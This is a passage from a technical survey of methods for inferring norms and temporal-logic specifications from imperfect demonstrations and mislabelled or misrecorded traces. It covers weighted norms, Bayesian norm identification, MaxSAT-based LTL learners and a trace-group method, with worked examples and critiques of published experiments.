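The other domain, CleaningWorld, has a vacuum robot with a small battery. The intended specification was to keep vacuuming until the room is clean, **G**((**X** vacuum) **U** roomClean), where **X** means "at the next step". No run returned this formula as Pareto-efficient, but every run returned "always clean" and **G F** roomClean, "clean again and again". The latter is two symbols shorter than the intended formula and scores slightly better on both objectives. According to Kasenberg and Scheutz, the returned formulas arguably describe the behaviour better than the intended one.

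However, the room was never clean in the recordings, which end with one of five units of dirt still on the floor. "Always clean" fails at every recorded step, so under the state-based objective its whole advantage comes from the random actions assumed to follow the recording. Those actions are presumably more likely to finish cleaning a nearly clean room than a dirtier one.

Both demonstrators were programs that minimised violation cost. Their violations came from bad luck or a limited battery, and Kasenberg and Scheutz did not add careless violations. The method was also slow. With the action-based objective, it averaged more than nine hours in CleaningWorld, which has only 77 states. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues called this running time the method's fundamental drawback when they introduced their maximum-entropy score.

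### Giving each norm a weight

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) give an agent several norms, each a formula with a positive weight. The agent can suspend each norm separately, and it plans to minimize the expected value of Σ *wᵢ* Viol(φᵢ, *w*), where *wᵢ* is the weight of norm φᵢ.

One example is a cleaning robot with discount factor γ = 0.99 and four norms. Keeping the rooms clean has weight 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200 and preventing injury to people 40,000. The robot finds a puddle that will dry in three steps but would damage it if vacuumed. It waits, because the weighted violation is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming. If it finds broken glass instead, a person has a 12.5% chance of walking into the room at each step. Leaving the glass for one step gives a weighted violation of 1 + 40,000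 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it despite the damage.

If the robot can warn the person about the glass, it interrupts a phone call to do so and never removes the glass. The expected cost is 103.96, of which 100 comes from the room staying dirty forever. That 100 depends entirely on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.999, it would be 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

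### An early entry that shows a priority

In these examples, the designer chooses the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, infer them from behaviour instead. The norms are given, and the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1.

Suppose a worker has two norms: scan before entering, and never leave an injured colleague unattended. The norms have weights *w*ₛ and *w*ₕ, respectively. In an emergency, going straight in incurs a penalty of *w*ₛ, while scanning first leaves the colleague unattended for four steps and incurs a penalty of 4*w*ₕ. If the weights sum to 1, she should go straight in whenever *w*ₛ is below 0.8.

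Kasenberg and Scheutz use a Boltzmann policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), so β serves as the rationality coefficient. Suppose β is 10 and she makes twenty visits, scanning first on the seventeen ordinary ones and going straight in on the three emergencies.

| Weights (scan, help) | Scans first on an ordinary visit | Goes straight in during an emergency | Likelihood of all 20 visits |
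|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 50% | almost 100% | 0.0000076 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 0.89 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.7% | 0.0000003 |

If scanning and helping have equal weights, the three early entries are almost certain, so they are evidence against scanning mattering much more than helping, but not against the scanning norm itself. The ordinary visits show that the norm exists, since she would otherwise have no reason to scan first seventeen times in a row. A fixed error probability would penalise the scanning rule for all three emergencies.

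The published program does not compute this likelihood. It searches for weights that minimise the relative entropy (KL divergence) between the demonstrator's observed policy and the Boltzmann policy, summed over the states she is likely to pass through. To construct the observed policy, it again lists every action she took in each state and treats them as equally likely, assuming that she acts optimally.

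This shortcut doesn't account for occasional mistakes. If the worker forgets to scan on one ordinary visit, the observed policy becomes an even split between scanning first and going straight in, whether she scanned on 17 other visits or 1,700. In this example, the best-fitting weight for the scanning norm would then be zero.

### Recovering weights on a grid

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the program on a three-by-three grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left cell and should spend as much time as possible in the top-left "good" cell, but a bad cell lies between them. Moves go in the intended direction 80% of the time. The best policy depends on the ratio of the weight on avoiding the bad cell to the weight on reaching the good cell. When the ratio is below about 1.82, the agent goes straight through the bad cell. It detours through the centre when the ratio is between about 1.82 and 9.5,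 and goes round the far side when it is between about 9.5 and 14. Above about 14, the agent no longer tries to reach the good cell.

For each of these behaviours, the program received ten demonstrations of ten steps each. The list also contained two distracting norms that required the opposite of the real ones.

| Best behaviour | True weights (good cell, avoid bad cell) | Recovered weights | Weight on distracting norms |
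|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0 |
| Through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002 |
| Round the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0.019 |
| Give up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066 |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly. They differ from the true weights because a range of weights produces the same behaviour. Only more varied conflicts could narrow that range.

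In the last case, the program assigned no weight to reaching the good cell and some weight to staying out of it, so the resulting policy was wrong in some states. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a larger β would help, but the demonstrations also provided little evidence about the good cell, because the demonstrator always put avoiding the bad cell first.

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner generated all the demonstrations, so these tests did not include mistakes either. With β set to 150, an action that scores 0.05 worse than another is about 1,800 times less likely. The running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, which they say makes the method impractical on real systems. They also concede that the duration of a real moral violation probably isn't the main factor in how bad it is.

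### Compliance rates and sanctions

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, models demonstrators who sometimes ignore a norm without having a better reason. The agents travel through a graph under norms such as "never visit this node" or "after this node, go to that one". The observer knows each agent's goal and its possible plans.

The model assumes that an agent decides to comply with probability *c*. If it does, it picks at random from the plans that obey the norm. Otherwise, it picks at random from all its plans, some of which may obey the norm anyway. Suppose a share *r* of the plans obey the norm and all plans are equally likely. Compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms, observing a complete plan multiplies the odds of the norm by

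- *c*/*r* + 1 − *c* if the plan obeys it, and
- 1 − *c* if the plan violates it.

With *c* = 0.99, a violation divides the odds by 100. If the norm rules out half the plans, each compliant plan multiplies the odds by 1.99, so about seven offset one violation.

Other agents' reactions also provide evidence. Cranefield and colleagues assume that others notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice, and that each step has a 1% chance of a punishment unrelated to norms. A sanction is then 98 times as likely after a violation as it would be without the norm.

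With *c* = 0.99, a sanctioned violation leaves the odds that the rule exists almost unchanged, because the sanction offsets the evidence from the violation. An unsanctioned violation divides the odds by about 5,000. If only 70% of agents decide to comply, a sanctioned violation multiplies the odds by 29, so a violation can be good evidence that a rule exists when someone sanctions it.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random graph with 35 nodes and seven norms, averaging results over 50 repetitions. They measured precision as the share of the learner's own plans that obeyed the true norms, and recall as the share of norm-compliant plans that the learner would use. After the learner observed 20 paths with sanctions, precision was 65% and recall 96% when agents ignored the norms 1% of the time, compared with 57% and 74% when agents always ignored them.

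Two earlier methods had recall of 5% or less after 20 paths because they inferred too many restrictions. Cranefield and colleagues caution that they wrote the test norms in their own notation, and the earlier methods may have been less able to express those norms. The effect of sanctions is less clear because the results section reports that, with 30% violations, sanctions raised precision and lowered recall, but the conclusion says that they substantially improve recall.

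The learner compares each norm separately with the absence of norms. If an agent breaks one norm to keep another, the model treats the agent as having ignored the first. The experiments did not examine conflicts between norms.

### Later compliance models

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) combines penalties for norm violations with Bayesian learning. The learner assumes that all other agents know the norms and take them into account when planning, so it assigns a lower probability to actions that would incur a penalty. In the main test, the learner observed three experienced agents for 300 steps in a simulated orchard, where they followed five of 68 candidate norms.

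The learner identified most of the five norms, but its average confidence in one was only 0.4. That norm required a farmer to pay the agent who cleaned the river, and the farmer had to chase the cleaner to do so. Because the norm was hard to satisfy, the learner often concluded that it did not exist. Recall reached 0.83, but precision was only 0.32, partly because of what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the learner inferred that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning meant that the data rarely showed agents moving in those conditions.

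To keep the calculation manageable, the program updates its belief in each norm as if no other norm existed. The agents it observes follow several norms at once, but the program cannot use one norm to explain why an agent broke another.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes uncertainty about sanctions by immediately and publicly sanctioning every violation and nothing else. A newcomer to its simulated community has 200 steps to infer an arbitrary hidden norm, and at least one other agent breaks the norm during those steps. Afterwards, the best language model tested completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves but learned little from seeing others sanctioned. Even error-free sanctions therefore do not help a learner that cannot connect them to the act that drew them.

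*PAVE* (2026) simulates justified rule-breaking, such as crossing on a red light to escape a fire. It prompts a language model to judge whether a violation is necessary and proportionate and whether a compliant alternative exists. It describes how agents might decide to break a known rule, but does not infer rules from their behaviour.

### A conflict with a norm that is not on the list

A weighted model can explain a violation only if the norm that outweighed the broken one is among its candidates. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* requires a complete list of candidate norms in advance. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest combining this method with their earlier formula search to learn norms and weights together, but they did not test the combination.

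Suppose the designer replaces the helping norm on the worker's list with one that is irrelevant to storeroom visits. Going straight in now carries a penalty of *w*ₛ on every visit, and scanning first carries none, so the model gives going straight in the same probability in an emergency as on any other day. With β = 10, the weight that makes the twenty visits most probable is 0.17, at which she goes straight in 15% of the time. The model now amounts to a fixed error probability, under which her three decisions to help are random lapses by someone who cares little about scanning.

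The likelihood of the data also falls, from 0.89 to 0.0002. The designer could take this drop as a sign that something is missing, but she could not tell from it whether to add another norm or write an exception into the scanning rule.

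## Allowing a share of wrong labels: SAT and MaxSAT learners

In 2021, Gaglione and colleagues designed a learner for accurately recorded traces that a reviewer has sometimes mislabelled. It needs both accepted and rejected traces. It can return any LTL formula instead of filling in a template, and the formula may contradict a limited share of the labels. The learner builds on Neider and Gavran's exact algorithm from 2018.

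### Writing the search as a SAT problem

Neider and Gavran use a SAT solver to check whether any formula of size *n*, meaning one with *n* distinct subformulas, agrees with every label. They start with *n* = 1 and add one whenever the solver finds no solution, so the first formula they find is as small as possible. The loose storeroom rule, **F** scan, has size 2; the strict rule, ¬enter **U** scan, has size 4; and the exception rule, alarm ∨ (¬enter **U** scan), has size 6.

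The encoding treats the unknown formula as a tree with *n* numbered nodes, in which repeated subformulas share a node. The root is node *n*, and every child has a lower number than its parent. The solver has to choose true or false for each of these variables:

- *x*(*i*, λ) is true if node *i* carries the symbol λ, which is a proposition or an operator.
- *l*(*i*, *j*) and *r*(*i*, *j*) are true if node *j* is the left or right child of node *i*.
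- *y*(*u*, *i*, *t*) is true if the subformula at node *i* holds at position *t* of the trace *u*.

One group of constraints makes sure that the first two kinds of variable describe a proper formula. For example, each node must carry exactly one symbol, and node 1 must carry a proposition. A second group defines the *y* variables. If node *i* carries ¬ and its child is node *j*, then *y*(*u*, *i*, *t*) must be the opposite of *y*(*u*, *j*, *t*). If node *i* carries **U**, then *y*(*u*, *i*, *t*) must be true exactly when the right child holds at some position from *t* onwards and the left child holds at every position from *t* until then.

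For the strict rule, node 1 carries *enter*, node 2 carries ¬, node 3 carries *scan* and node 4 carries **U**. On the trace {}, {enter}, {scan}, the constraints force these values:

| Node | Subformula | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enter | false | true | false |
| 2 | ¬enter | true | false | true |
| 3 | scan | false | false | true |
| 4 | ¬enter **U** scan | false | false | true |

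The trace's label adds one more constraint, that the root at position 1 must be true if the reviewer accepted the trace and false if they rejected it. Here the root is false, so the strict rule agrees with a label of "rejected".

Neider and Gavran wrote their version for infinite traces that eventually repeat the same loop, and Gaglione and colleagues adapted it to finite traces. In both versions, the search gets much harder as *n* grows. The number of constraints rises with the cube of the formula's size, and the running time exponentially with the number of sizes the program has to try.

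### What one wrong label does

Suppose the sample contains only the seventeen ordinary accepted traces and the ten rejected ones. The strict rule agrees with all 27 labels, so the search ends at size 4 or earlier. Now suppose the reviewer wrongly accepts one more early entry, with no alarm sounding. Its label requires the root to be true at position 1, but the strict rule makes it false. Unless another formula of size 4 fits, the solver finds no solution and the program moves on to sizes 5, 6 and 7, looking for a formula that makes an exception for this trace.

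There may be no such formula. With only three propositions, short traces often coincide, so the wrongly accepted trace could be identical to one of the ten the reviewer rejected. Every formula classifies identical traces the same way, so no formula of any size can agree with both labels, and the search never ends. Neider and Gavran guarantee an answer only for samples in which no trace has both labels.

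Their experiments included what they call noise, an extra proposition unrelated to the rule. The learner could leave this proposition out of the formula, but it has no comparable way to ignore a wrong label.

### Labels as soft constraints

A MaxSAT solver handles constraints that cannot all hold at once. The user marks some constraints as hard and gives each of the others, called soft constraints, a weight. The solver then finds a solution that satisfies every hard constraint and maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft constraints.

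Gaglione and colleagues make the constraints on the tree and on the *y* variables hard. Without them, the solver could return a malformed formula or wrongly determine whether a trace satisfies it. Only the label constraints are soft. Each trace has a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. In the simplest case the weights are equal, so each of the thirty storeroom traces has a weight of 1/30.

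The formula's loss is the total weight of the labels it contradicts, which for equal weights is the share of traces it misclassifies. The user chooses a misclassification threshold κ. As before, the program starts with formulas of size 1 and works upwards, but it now stops at the first size where some formula has a loss of κ or less. Gaglione and colleagues prove that no smaller formula meets the threshold. If several formulas of that size qualify, the solver returns one with the lowest loss.

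### The error probability behind the count

Counting misclassified traces is equivalent to using the complexity-independent likelihood of Shah and colleagues, with ε as the probability that the reviewer gets a label wrong. If a formula contradicts *m* of *N* labels, its log-likelihood is

*N* ln(1 − ε) − *m* ln((1 − ε)/ε).

Only the second term depends on the formula. If ε is below one half, this term subtracts the same positive amount for each contradicted label (2.9 nats when ε = 0.05). Estimating ε separately for each formula does not change the ranking of formulas, as long as none contradicts more than half the labels.

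Like the two error rates in BayesLTL, the weights can allow for one kind of mistake being more common than the other. Suppose reviewers accept 20% of bad entries but reject only 1% of good ones. The loss should then be ln(0.99/0.20), or 1.6 nats, when a formula contradicts an accepted label, and ln(0.80/0.01), or 4.4 nats, when it contradicts a rejected one. The first loss is smaller because wrong acceptances are more common. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights give the strict rule a loss of 0.063 on the thirty storeroom traces, compared with 0.10 under equal weights. Gaglione and colleagues do not use the weights this way, but their algorithm accepts any positive values.

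### What the threshold adds

The stopping rule based on κ favors short formulas, which the likelihood does not. Once the program finds a formula within the threshold, it never tries a longer one, even if the longer one would fit much better. If the three storeroom rules were the only candidates, κ alone would determine which one the program returned.

| Rule | Size | Labels contradicted | Values of κ that select it |
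|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2 | 10 of 30 | 1/3 or more |
| Strict | 4 | 3 of 30 | from 0.10 to just below 1/3 |
| Exception | 6 | none | below 0.10 |

A Bayesian learner would compare the prior penalty for the exception rule's two extra subformulas with the log-likelihood gained by removing three mistakes. With ε = 0.05, the gain is 8.8 nats, so the strict rule would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 4.4 nats per extra subformula. The threshold involves no such comparison. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would raise the gain to 88 nats, but at κ = 0.10 the program would still return the strict rule.

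However, if the site had kept nine rejected traces instead of ten, the strict rule would contradict 3 of 29 labels, or 10.3%, and the program would return the exception rule, even though the three disputed traces would be the same. With a hundred rejected traces, the strict rule's loss would fall to 2.5%.

An unrestricted search also considers formulas such as (enter → alarm) **U** scan, which means that until someone scans, anyone who enters does so while an alarm is sounding. If the alarms were still sounding when the three people went in, this formula and the exception rule both fit all thirty labels, and the program would choose this one because it is shorter, with size 5. Unlike the exception rule, it requires a scan eventually even during an alarm, and it also excuses people when the alarm starts after they arrive.

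The value of κ should be higher than the expected error rate. If each of 100 labels has a 5% chance of being wrong, more than five will be wrong 38% of the time, and κ = 0.05 will then exclude the true formula. With κ = 0.10, the true formula is excluded about 1% of the time. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2022) point out in *MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data* that if the true formula is within the threshold, the program's answer is no larger than the true formula. The answer can still be a different formula, and with 5% of the labels wrong and κ = 0.10, it may disagree with the true formula on up to 15% of the traces.

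### Tests with flipped labels

The MaxSAT learner was tested on the same 148 samples on which the exact algorithm performed badly because of wrong labels. Gaglione and colleagues generated the samples from twelve formulas. Nine are standard patterns, such as "*p* never happens" and "if *q* ever happens, *p* does not happen before it", and three join several simpler conditions with "or". No trace was longer than 15 steps. In the table, the noisy samples have up to 5% of their labels flipped, and the first row repeats the exact algorithm's results for comparison.

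| Learner | Timeouts, clean | Mean time, clean | Mean size, clean | Timeouts, noisy | Mean time, noisy | Mean size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 36 | 293 s | 3.76 | 124 | 781 s | 5.96 |
| κ = 0.001 | 47 | 357 s | 3.47 | 130 | 801 s | 4.89 |
| κ = 0.05 | 27 | 218 s | 2.86 | 87 | 549 s | 2.95 |
| κ = 0.1 | 26 | 212 s | 2.59 | 40 | 276 s | 2.54 |

The mean times apparently count each timeout as the full 900 seconds. If so, the exact learner's 124 timeouts account for 754 of the 781 seconds in its mean time, so the mean times mostly reflect the number of timeouts. On the noisy samples, the mean size is calculated from 108 finished runs for κ = 0.1 and from 24 for the exact learner.

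With κ = 0.001, the MaxSAT learner allows one mistake in a sample of 1,000 traces and none in a smaller sample. This is almost the same task as exact learning, but the MaxSAT learner does slightly worse than the exact learner because MaxSAT problems are harder to solve than SAT problems. With κ = 0.1, the MaxSAT learner finished 84 more of the noisy samples than the exact learner. It is faster because it stops at a smaller formula size, and Gaglione and colleagues found no gain in running time where both learners returned formulas of the same size.

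At κ = 0.05, the true formula was always within the threshold, because at most 5% of the labels were wrong. The learner still timed out on 87 noisy samples, compared with 27 clean ones. A formula shorter than the true one usually makes some mistakes even when the labels are correct, and on the noisy samples the flipped labels already accounted for most of the errors the threshold allowed. The learner therefore had to search larger formulas, where it was more likely to run out of time.

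On clean data, tolerating wrong labels must have made many of the learned formulas too simple. Every label was correct, and the exact learner returns the smallest formula that agrees with all of them, so any smaller formula contradicts at least one correct label. With κ = 0.1, the mean size fell from 3.76 to 2.59, even though the learner finished ten more samples. Only three of the twelve original formulas have a size of 3 or less.

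Neither version of the paper reports how often the learner recovered the original formula, or how well its formulas performed on new traces. The tests therefore show that allowing mistakes makes the search faster and the formulas shorter on noisy data, but they don't show that the formulas are right. Kim and colleagues' tests of BayesLTL, which checked the learned formulas against the unswapped data, are better evidence that a learner can recover a rule by counting mistakes.

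### Splitting the traces with a decision tree

Large formulas take too long to find in one piece, so both groups also build them from smaller ones. A decision tree tests each trace against one formula after another, with each result determining the next formula, until it accepts or rejects the trace. The whole tree is equivalent to a single LTL formula.

Neider and Gavran collect small formulas by running their exact learner on random subsets of the traces, then use a standard algorithm to arrange them in a tree that classifies every trace correctly. With subsets of three accepted and three rejected traces, this finished on all 192 of their samples, some with thousands of traces. Gaglione and colleagues instead run the MaxSAT learner at each branching point to look for the smallest formula that separates accepted from rejected traces well enough to reach a score set by the parameter μ. The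 program then splits the traces by that formula and repeats this on each part. It stops splitting a part when the share of accepted traces or the share of rejected traces in it is at most κ.

Weighting all traces equally is a problem here when one label is rare. In a sample with one accepted trace and 99 rejected ones, the formula *false* classifies 99% of the traces correctly but rejects all of them. Gaglione and colleagues therefore give each label half of the total weight. The formula *false* then scores 0.5, and any formula that scores higher must separate some traces from others.

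In the storeroom example, the tree can capture an exception that the single formula misses. Suppose κ is 0.10 and the first test is the strict rule, which scores 0.925. The seventeen people who satisfy it are all in the accepted group, so that branch needs no further split. The other branch has three accepted traces and ten rejected ones. Its accepted share is 23%, well above κ, so the program splits it again, and the single proposition *alarm* separates the two groups perfectly. The resulting tree expresses the exception rule, accepting anyone who satisfies the strict rule or arrives during an alarm. The MaxSAT learner with the same κ would have stopped at the strict rule, because the three misclassified traces are only 10% of all thirty.

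However, the tree would split just as readily if the three labels were mistakes. It would then look for any property that the three wrongly accepted traces shared, such as a flickering light. In the tests, the trees were much larger than the single formulas. With κ = 0.05 and μ = 0.8, the program timed out on 85 noisy samples and returned formulas with a mean size of 7.05. With μ = 0.6, it timed out on only 38, but the mean size was 56.55. Few people could read a formula that long and check it for nonsensical exceptions.

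### Numerical signals

The 2022 journal version extends both learners to STL. The solver must now also find a threshold for each condition, such as θ in "speed is at least θ", and the start and end of the time window for each "until". Finding these numbers requires a MaxSMT solver, which combines MaxSAT with arithmetic. The labels remain the soft constraints, and a signal that narrowly misses a threshold counts as a full mistake.

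Gaglione and colleagues tested this on simulations of a robot that pushes a ball. The robot had learned four strategies, and the researchers wanted to describe each one with a formula. For each strategy, the sample contained 150 accepted signals from that strategy and 150 rejected signals from the other three. For one strategy, the learner took 37 seconds to find a formula of size 2 that misclassified 58 of the 300 signals. It took 38 minutes to find one of size 3, which misclassified 47.

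The labels were correct, since each signal's strategy determined its label. The formula misclassified 47 signals because it was too simple to describe the strategy. The decision-tree version classified all the signals correctly for each strategy, so the signals contained enough information to distinguish the strategies. In this experiment, κ was the amount of inaccuracy the user would accept in return for a short formula and a quick answer. The program cannot distinguish this use of κ from tolerance for wrong labels, and a user cannot tell from a loss of 15% whether the labels are wrong or the formula is too simple.

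### When every trace is an accepted one

These learners need rejected traces. Without them, the formula *true* has no loss, and raising κ only admits more formulas of the same or smaller size. On the twenty accepted storeroom traces, the strict rule contradicts three labels and the loose rule contradicts none. The strict rule is also longer, so the learner won't select it at any value of κ.

Gaglione and colleagues, in their overview of the same year, describe a different objective for this case. The user sets a maximum formula size, and the learner returns a formula that every accepted trace satisfies and that is as specific as possible, meaning no other fitting formula within the limit allows strictly fewer traces. The program generates rejected traces to rule out formulas it has already found too general. From 10,000 flight recordings of a drone, divided into three groups, it learned,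 among other things, that the drone either always glides or never glides.

This method again requires a perfect fit. In the storeroom, the three alarm traces exclude the strict rule, just as they would if the reviewer had accepted them by mistake. Allowing a few misfits would not be a simple fix, because a learner that searches for the most specific formula and can leave out one trace in twenty would leave out whichever one let it narrow the formula most, even if all twenty people had obeyed the rule.

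*What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) lists the main LTL learners in a table with twelve entries. The five that tolerate noise all need rejected traces. The two that learn from accepted traces alone require a formula that fits every trace. Bayesian learners such as Shah and colleagues', which the survey discusses separately, can tolerate noise and learn from accepted traces alone, but they choose from a fixed set of templates.

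### Later learners

Of the five noise-tolerant entries, only the MaxSAT learner guarantees the smallest formula within its threshold. Two others search by enumeration. Scarlet collects patterns of the form "*p*, and later *q*" and combines them. The other uses a graphics processor to test huge numbers of formulas in parallel, and Neider and Roy consider it perhaps the most scalable of all. The last two train a neural network on the labelled traces, then read a formula off its weights. They can handle large, noisy data sets but offer no guarantees. Neider and Roy add that almost any learner based on a constraint solver could tolerate noise by making its label constraints soft, if the solver allows it.

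Some recent learners resemble these but still assume every label is correct. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) uses MaxSAT to optimise user-stated objectives, but its formula must agree with all the examples. Roy and Huang offer an approximate mode alongside their exact one. The approximate mode limits the chance of accepting a formula that disagrees with the teacher on more than a chosen share of new traces. It tolerates a slightly wrong formula, but the formula must still match every answer the teacher has given.

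BOLT, Bathie and colleagues' fast exact learner from 2025, could make wrong labels harder to notice. It enumerates small formulas, usually up to about size 8, and if none fits, it combines them with "and" and "or". This builds large formulas quickly, but it is also the easiest way to fit a wrong label, since "or" can attach a special case to an otherwise sensible rule. Older exact learners usually timed out on noisy samples, which was at least a sign that something was wrong, whereas a faster learner may return a long formula that agrees with every wrong label.

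Making such a learner tolerate wrong labels might not take much work. For each formula, BOLT already stores one bit per trace, recording whether the trace satisfies the formula. Counting the bits that differ from the labels gives the number of labels the formula contradicts, so the program could keep formulas with a few mismatches instead of none. Deciding how many mismatches to allow would be harder.

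### Which labels are wrong

All the learners that count mistakes assume that each trace accurately records what happened and that every trace is equally likely to be mislabelled. The published tests flip labels at random, which satisfies both assumptions and so favours these learners. When Fahim and colleagues corrupted the traces themselves, violating the first assumption, the MaxSAT learner often returned formulas with no temporal structure.

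The storeroom example violates the second one. With κ = 0.10, the learner returns the strict rule and treats the three accepted alarm entries as reviewer errors, although the reviewer was following the site's policy. The solver's output identifies the labels that the rule contradicts, so a person could read those three traces and see the alarm in each. This check becomes more important as κ rises, because a formula can stay within the threshold while misclassifying every trace from a situation that makes up less than κ of the data, as emergencies usually do.

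## When the recording is wrong and the demonstrator is not

The storeroom's fast clock logs a compliant visitor's scan after her entry. A learner that can only account for wrong labels cannot handle this error well. In July 2026, Fahim and colleagues proposed keeping the label and allowing the trace to change instead.

One method replaces each observed trace with a set containing that trace and every other trace that a few recording errors could have turned into it. The formula has to fit at least one trace in the set. If the recording errors stay within the assumed limit, the set includes what really happened, so the true specification always fits.

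### Listing the possible traces

Call the truth value of one proposition at one step a reading. The Hamming distance between two traces of equal length is the number of readings on which they differ, and the group for an observed trace contains every trace within distance *k* of it. Fahim and colleagues give the example of the two-step trace {a}, {b}, with two propositions and *k* = 1. Its group has five members:

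- {a}, {b}, the trace as observed;
- {}, {b}, if the first *a* was a false reading;
- {a, b}, {b}, if the recorder missed a *b* at the first step;
- {a}, {a, b}, if it missed an *a* at the second step;
- {a}, {}, if the second *b* was a false reading.

With *k* = 2 the group has 11 members, and with *k* = 4 it contains all 16 possible traces, so the observation carries no information. In general, a trace with ℓ steps and *m* propositions has ℓ*m* readings, and its group contains one trace for every way of changing at most *k* of them. With three propositions, the groups grow as follows.

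| Steps | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 22 | 57 |
| 5 | 16 | 121 | 1,941 |
| 10 | 31 | 466 | 31,931 |
| 20 | 61 | 1,831 | 523,686 |

The size matters because the program extends the MaxSAT encoding, which needs a truth value for every subformula at every step of every trace. Each member of each group now needs its own set of these values.

### Selecting a member from each group

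The solver can't require every trace in an accepted group to satisfy the formula, since most of those traces never happened. Fahim and colleagues therefore give each possible trace *w* a selection variable *z*(*w*). When *z*(*w*) is true, *w* must satisfy the formula if its group was accepted and violate it if its group was rejected. When *z*(*w*) is false, *w* may do either.

On their own, these constraints would let the solver select nothing. A group constraint therefore asks for at least one selected member in each group. This is the only soft constraint, and the solver minimises the share of groups that break it:

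(1/|T|) × Σ Π (1 − *z*(*w*)),

where the sum covers the |T| observed traces and each product covers the members of one group. True counts as 1 and false as 0, so the product is 1 if the solver selected no member of the group and 0 otherwise. Minimising a numerical expression in true-or-false variables is called pseudo-Boolean optimisation.

The threshold κ now limits the share of groups with no fitting member. It allows for wrong labels and for traces with more than *k* errors.

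As printed, the constraints give each trace one selection variable even if it belongs to both an accepted and a rejected group. If selected, such a trace would have to both satisfy and violate the formula, so the solver can never select it.

### What one changed reading can excuse

In the storeroom, a three-step trace has nine readings, so its group has ten members when *k* = 1. For the early entry {}, {enter}, {scan}, three of the ten members satisfy the strict rule, ¬enter **U** scan: one adds a scan at the first step, one adds a scan at the entry, and one deletes the entry. The strict rule therefore fits the group whether or not the woman complied, and it would fit all twenty accepted traces even if every one showed an early entry.

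None of these corrections accounts for the fast clock. If she scanned at step 1 and entered at step 2, but the scan was logged at step 3, two readings are wrong, because the scan is missing from step 1 and appears at step 3. The group therefore contains the true trace only if *k* is at least 2.

Changing readings helps short formulas even more. Any trace is at most one change away from a trace in which a given proposition holds at the first step, and at most one change away from a trace in which it does not. Under the definition of the problem, a single proposition therefore fits any data set perfectly once *k* is 1 or more, whatever the labels. For the thirty storeroom traces, the formula *scan*, "the person scans at the first step", has no loss, although nobody in the data scans then. (If the alarm sounded throughout the three alarm traces, no accepted group overlaps a rejected one, so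 the shared selection variables do not prevent this.)

The learner needs other information to rule out such formulas. Fahim and colleagues let the user list critical propositions that must appear in the formula. If the list contains *enter*, this excludes *scan* alone, but not *scan* ∨ (*scan* ∧ *enter*), which is logically equivalent to *scan*.

### The heating and cooling test

In their main test, Fahim and colleagues used **G**((hot ∧ occupied) → **X** cooling) as the true specification for a building's climate control. This formula means that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the cooling must be on at the next step. They generated accepted and rejected traces from it, then changed readings of one proposition within a short stretch of each trace. They set *k* to 1 and κ to 0.25.

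They compared their program with the MaxSAT learner of Gaglione and colleagues, in its original form and in a form modified to accept the list of critical propositions, which for this test were *cooling* and *occupied*. The original learner took between 0.09 and 8.2 seconds and returned formulas such as **X** hot. The table gives the results for their program and the modified learner.

| Damaged readings | Modified MaxSAT learner | Trace-group learner |
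|---|---|---|
| *cooling*, steps 3–4 | **G**(cooling → **F** occupied), 2.3 s | **G**(cooling → occupied), 16.7 s |
| *hot*, steps 1–4 | **G**(cooling → occupied), 0.86 s | **G**(cooling → occupied), 27.2 s |
| *occupied*, steps 2–3 | cooling → **G** occupied, 0.8 s | **G**(cooling → occupied), 6.5 s |
| *occupied*, steps 3–4 | (**F** cooling) **U** occupied, 0.84 s | ((**F** occupied **U** cooling) → cooling) → **G** cooling, 73.1 s |

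In three of the four cases, the trace-group learner returned "always, if the cooling is on, the room is occupied". This reverses the implication and drops both the temperature and the delay. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge the reversal but argue that the formula captures an important pattern, in which the system detects occupancy before the cooling starts. But the formula only requires the room to be occupied at each step when the cooling is on, so it does not capture that order.

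The two rules can also conflict. If someone leaves a hot room just as the cooling is due to start, the true rule requires cooling the empty room and the learned rule forbids it. A controller that never switched the cooling on would satisfy the learned rule. Among all possible eight-step traces, the learned rule accepts 3% of those that obey the true rule and 13% of those that break it. The generated traces were presumably less varied, and if the cooling in them ran mostly when people were present, the learned rule, though reversed, would have fitted them well.

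The fourth formula is harder to read. It roughly requires the cooling to be either on throughout, or off at first and on later, so it rejects a cool, empty room where the cooling stays off.

The high value of κ may explain some of these results. The labels were correct before the damage, and the damage stayed within *k*, so the true formula should have fitted every group. A threshold of 0.25 let the program stop at a shorter formula that failed on up to a quarter of the groups. But in the fourth case, the learned formula has seven distinct subformulas, the same number as the true one, so size apparently favored neither.

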